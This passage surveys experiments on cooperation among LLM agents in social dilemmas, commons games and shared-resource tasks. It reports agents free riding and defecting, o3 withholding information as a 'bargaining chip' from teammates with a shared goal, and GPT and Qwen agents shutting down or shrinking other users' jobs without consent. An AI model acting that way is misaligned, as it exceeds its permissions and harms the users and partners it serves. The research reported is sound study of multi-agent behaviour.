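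Institutions can help agents cooperate. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, made the resource regrow at an unpredictable rate and let agents elect leaders who proposed policies. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without. Rehm let agents write binding laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs in which the lake lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

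Rehm also shrank the lake until its sustainable catch could feed only four of the five agents. An equal split no longer works, so the agents must decide who loses, which makes this version a much better test of bargaining than the original. Laws hardly helped, and only 2.5% of runs lasted without anyone starving. Agents often proposed laws to expel members but voted down almost all of these proposals. Switching on extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5%, which gives the objection some support in a harder setting, though most runs still failed.

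### Populations that drift apart

Hammond and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) with successive generations of agents, which bears more directly on disposition. The agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Everyone prospers if everyone gives, but a donor benefits from giving only if other agents later reward it.

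In GovSim, an agent that works out the arithmetic knows roughly what the group should do. The arithmetic in the donor game is trivial, and the hard part is deciding whether to be generous to agents who may not return the favour. Claude populations stayed much more cooperative in that game than the GPT-4 and Gemini ones, which suggests that cooperation depends on more than foresight.

Vallinder and Hughes compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a lighter model built for speed, while Claude and GPT-4o were closer in general ability, so the gap between Claude and GPT-4o is better evidence of a difference in disposition. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate in the original GovSim study, but its populations became less cooperative over the generations in the donor game.

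## Do stronger models cooperate more?

In GovSim, an agent must calculate how much fishing the lake can sustain, so a stronger model has an advantage whatever its motives. Other experiments simplify the arithmetic or state the rules in full, which makes it easier to see what an agent chooses once it understands the game. Stronger models do not reliably cooperate more in these experiments.

### Paying into a common pot

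In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The simulation multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven agents share one pot, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to each of them. The contributor therefore loses about 0.77 on every token, but if all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

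Each round, the agents also choose between two groups with separate pots. In one group, members can use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. The agents cannot talk, and the simulation reshuffles their names every round. The prompts include the rules but no goal.

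| Model | Average contribution | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The first two are general-purpose models and the others are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer.

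The high-effort group also earned less, because rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, including the one spent. Without punishment, agents who contribute 12.6 tokens on average would earn 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5. At high effort they earned 37.0, which is less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment therefore reduced each agent's earnings by more than 10 tokens a round, compared with about 2 at low effort. The high-effort figures come from a single run, but they show that agents can contribute more and still lose more tokens to punishment.

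This study mainly concerns the objection's last step, from what agents can do to what they will do. It also bears on premise 3, that capable agents can secure the better outcome, because the agents could enforce cooperation by joining a group with rewards and punishments. Llama and GPT-4o almost always joined that group, while o1-mini joined it 28% of the time. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, so it understood the incentive. But it had no stated goal and had to guess one, and free riding is the best choice for a selfish player in a group that cannot punish. o1-mini is also a small model, so its behaviour is weak evidence about more capable models in general.

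### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents have no incentive to be selfish. Ten copies of a model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Sending information carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy.

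The researchers told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue. The agents therefore shared a goal, so any failure was miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expected greater capability to reduce. A simple script completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting finished tasks immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

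Across all eight models, the correlation between output and general capability was 0.16 (p = 0.71). Yadav and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction and don't show that cooperation declines as capability rises. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is much clearer, since it persisted across five runs of each model.

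To find out why models failed, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asks for every piece an agent needs and the agents decide whether to reply, so a low score should indicate unwillingness to share. With automatic replies, the system answers every request truthfully and the agents only have to ask for what they need and submit their work, so a low score should indicate incompetence.

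| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the scheme well. It shares when asked, but does badly when it has to ask. o3 looks like the opposite case, a model that can do the work but declines to share.

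o3-mini does not fit. Automatic requests relieved it of a job, yet its output fell from 50% to 17%. Unwillingness alone cannot explain the fall, because o3-mini answered 95% of requests under normal conditions. With automatic requests it answered 77%. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%, and submitting a finished task requires no generosity. Perhaps the flood of requests overwhelmed it. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests when they were automatic, 65% instead of 45%, but completed half as many tasks. A low score with automatic requests can therefore reflect trouble handling messages as well as refusal to share.

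Besides this score, the agents' private notes are also evidence against o3. Yadav and colleagues searched them for phrases about withholding or bargaining, which appeared in 39% of o3's notes but only 0.1% of o3-mini's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody in the company needed to bargain. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output. But spelling out the steps (request, send, submit) also raised it by 83%, so o3 may partly have misunderstood what the researchers wanted.

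o3 is a hard case for the objection because it was able to cooperate and had the same goal as its partners, but still did not cooperate. This also suggests that Hammond and colleagues conceded too much when they expected more capable agents to miscoordinate less, though the problem may not last long, since a small bonus or a few lines of instructions greatly reduce it.

### Making cooperation pay

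*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead told each agent to maximise its own points. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (one with reasoning and one without) in four social dilemmas. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator).

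When they played each dilemma once, the newer models defected almost every time, including the two that did not use extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added cooperation mechanisms, which are changes to a game that can make cooperation pay for selfish players:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
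- **Reputation:** players change partners every round, but can see how a new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players may let a mediator choose for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating then earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player delegates, and the same as defecting if the other does not.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each does. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating earns 2. Cooperating against a defector also earns 2, and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is always better.

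The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table below, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common and the others died out.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
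| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

This is the best experimental support for premise 3. Selfish agents designed workable agreements and kept to them, and selection for individual success made cooperation more common. But Tewolde and colleagues supplied contracts that are always binding and mediators that never cheat, which are hard to get according to bargaining theory. Without any mechanism, the same selection removed what little cooperation there was.

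GPT-4o cooperated more than the newer models when cooperation was not rewarded, but earned the least under mediation and contracts, where it was rewarded. The newer models seem better at following incentives, which makes them more cooperative in some settings and less in others, depending largely on how people design those settings.

Reputation is a worrying exception, because many AI agents will deal mostly with strangers. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Showing the models more of a partner's past, including how its earlier partners behaved, made results slightly worse.

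### Stories and bare numbers

If a prompt asks a model to get the most points in a one-off dilemma, defecting is the correct answer, so it may reveal little about what the model would do in a realistic situation. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,535 high-stakes stories, such as one in which two rival defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story is structured as a simple game, and the model plays both sides.

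On average, the 15 models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of stories, and in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus reached that outcome 98% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 9%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached it 77% of the time. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between these rates and capability. The gap between Claude and Gemini probably reflects disposition, since both are leading models from the same month and could hardly fail to understand a two-option game.

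The prompt matters about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 75% of these Prisoner's Dilemmas, but almost always defected in CoopEval's one-off games. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish equilibrium action 91% of the time. Predicting how an agent will behave in a negotiation therefore requires testing it with the instructions its principal will give it.

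The researchers also added descriptions of various mechanisms to the prompts. A trusted mediator helped most, raising the success rate by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often took advantage by driving straight on.

### Copies and strangers

Most of these experiments pair a model with copies of itself. In GT-HarmBench, pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average than matched pairs, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

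*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how successful cooperation among copies of a model can mislead. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and try to collect 120 as a group over ten rounds. Each player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the total falls short, all players lose whatever they have left with probability p. Each player is certain to keep 20 units if everyone contributes a fair share, compared with an average of 40 × (1 − p) if no one contributes. For a group that is indifferent to risk, reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only if p is above one half.

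Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid at zero risk, when paying had no benefit. The apparent cooperation of such groups at high risk may therefore just be a habit of splitting the target. The habit can also be weak. When the researchers told agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3.

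Replacing one agent with a different model could make a group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When the researchers replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, which tends to stop contributing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The five Gemini agents had contributed exactly their share, which left nothing extra to cover a shortfall.

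Selection also promoted cooperation less reliably than in CoopEval. When agents copied higher earners within a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In populations of 30, where agents met many groups, it favoured the fair-sharing Gemini model at moderate and high risk. Competition can favour or undermine cooperation, depending on whom an agent has to outperform. Huynh and colleagues tested mostly small or fast models, so stronger ones might adapt better.

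### Models of late 2026

Newer models have replaced most of those above. Two studies from October 2026 test models closer to current systems, and both find that the stronger models do better but still fall well short.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent that serves everyone. In one task, researchers' agents share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The stronger model lost a somewhat smaller share of its single-agent score by working as a team, but it still lost more than half.

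Passivity caused much of the trouble. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault: they shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so being considerate did not always help the group.

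Simple fixes also worked here. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they had a leader who was told to rank jobs by value. In another task, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic, and firmer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. These agents mostly lacked a procedure, rather than having a deep conflict of interest, which would be harder to fix. A more capable model might eventually supply such a procedure for itself.

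*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games with hidden rules. In the harvest game, five agents share an orchard where picked apples grow back faster if more apples remain nearby. Opus 5.5 earned the most, and only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly beat a script that eats apples as fast as possible. Yet every team eventually stripped the orchard bare. Whether the orchard ends up bare is a crude measure of cooperation, since a team loses little by taking the last apples just before a game ends.

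In the other game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and over time fewer and fewer agents cleaned it. When Guo and colleagues mixed different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean for everyone, but it earned less as a result. Opus 5.5 discussed the dilemma explicitly in its notes, so it had recognized the problem. But the agents could not communicate, so it could not propose a deal.
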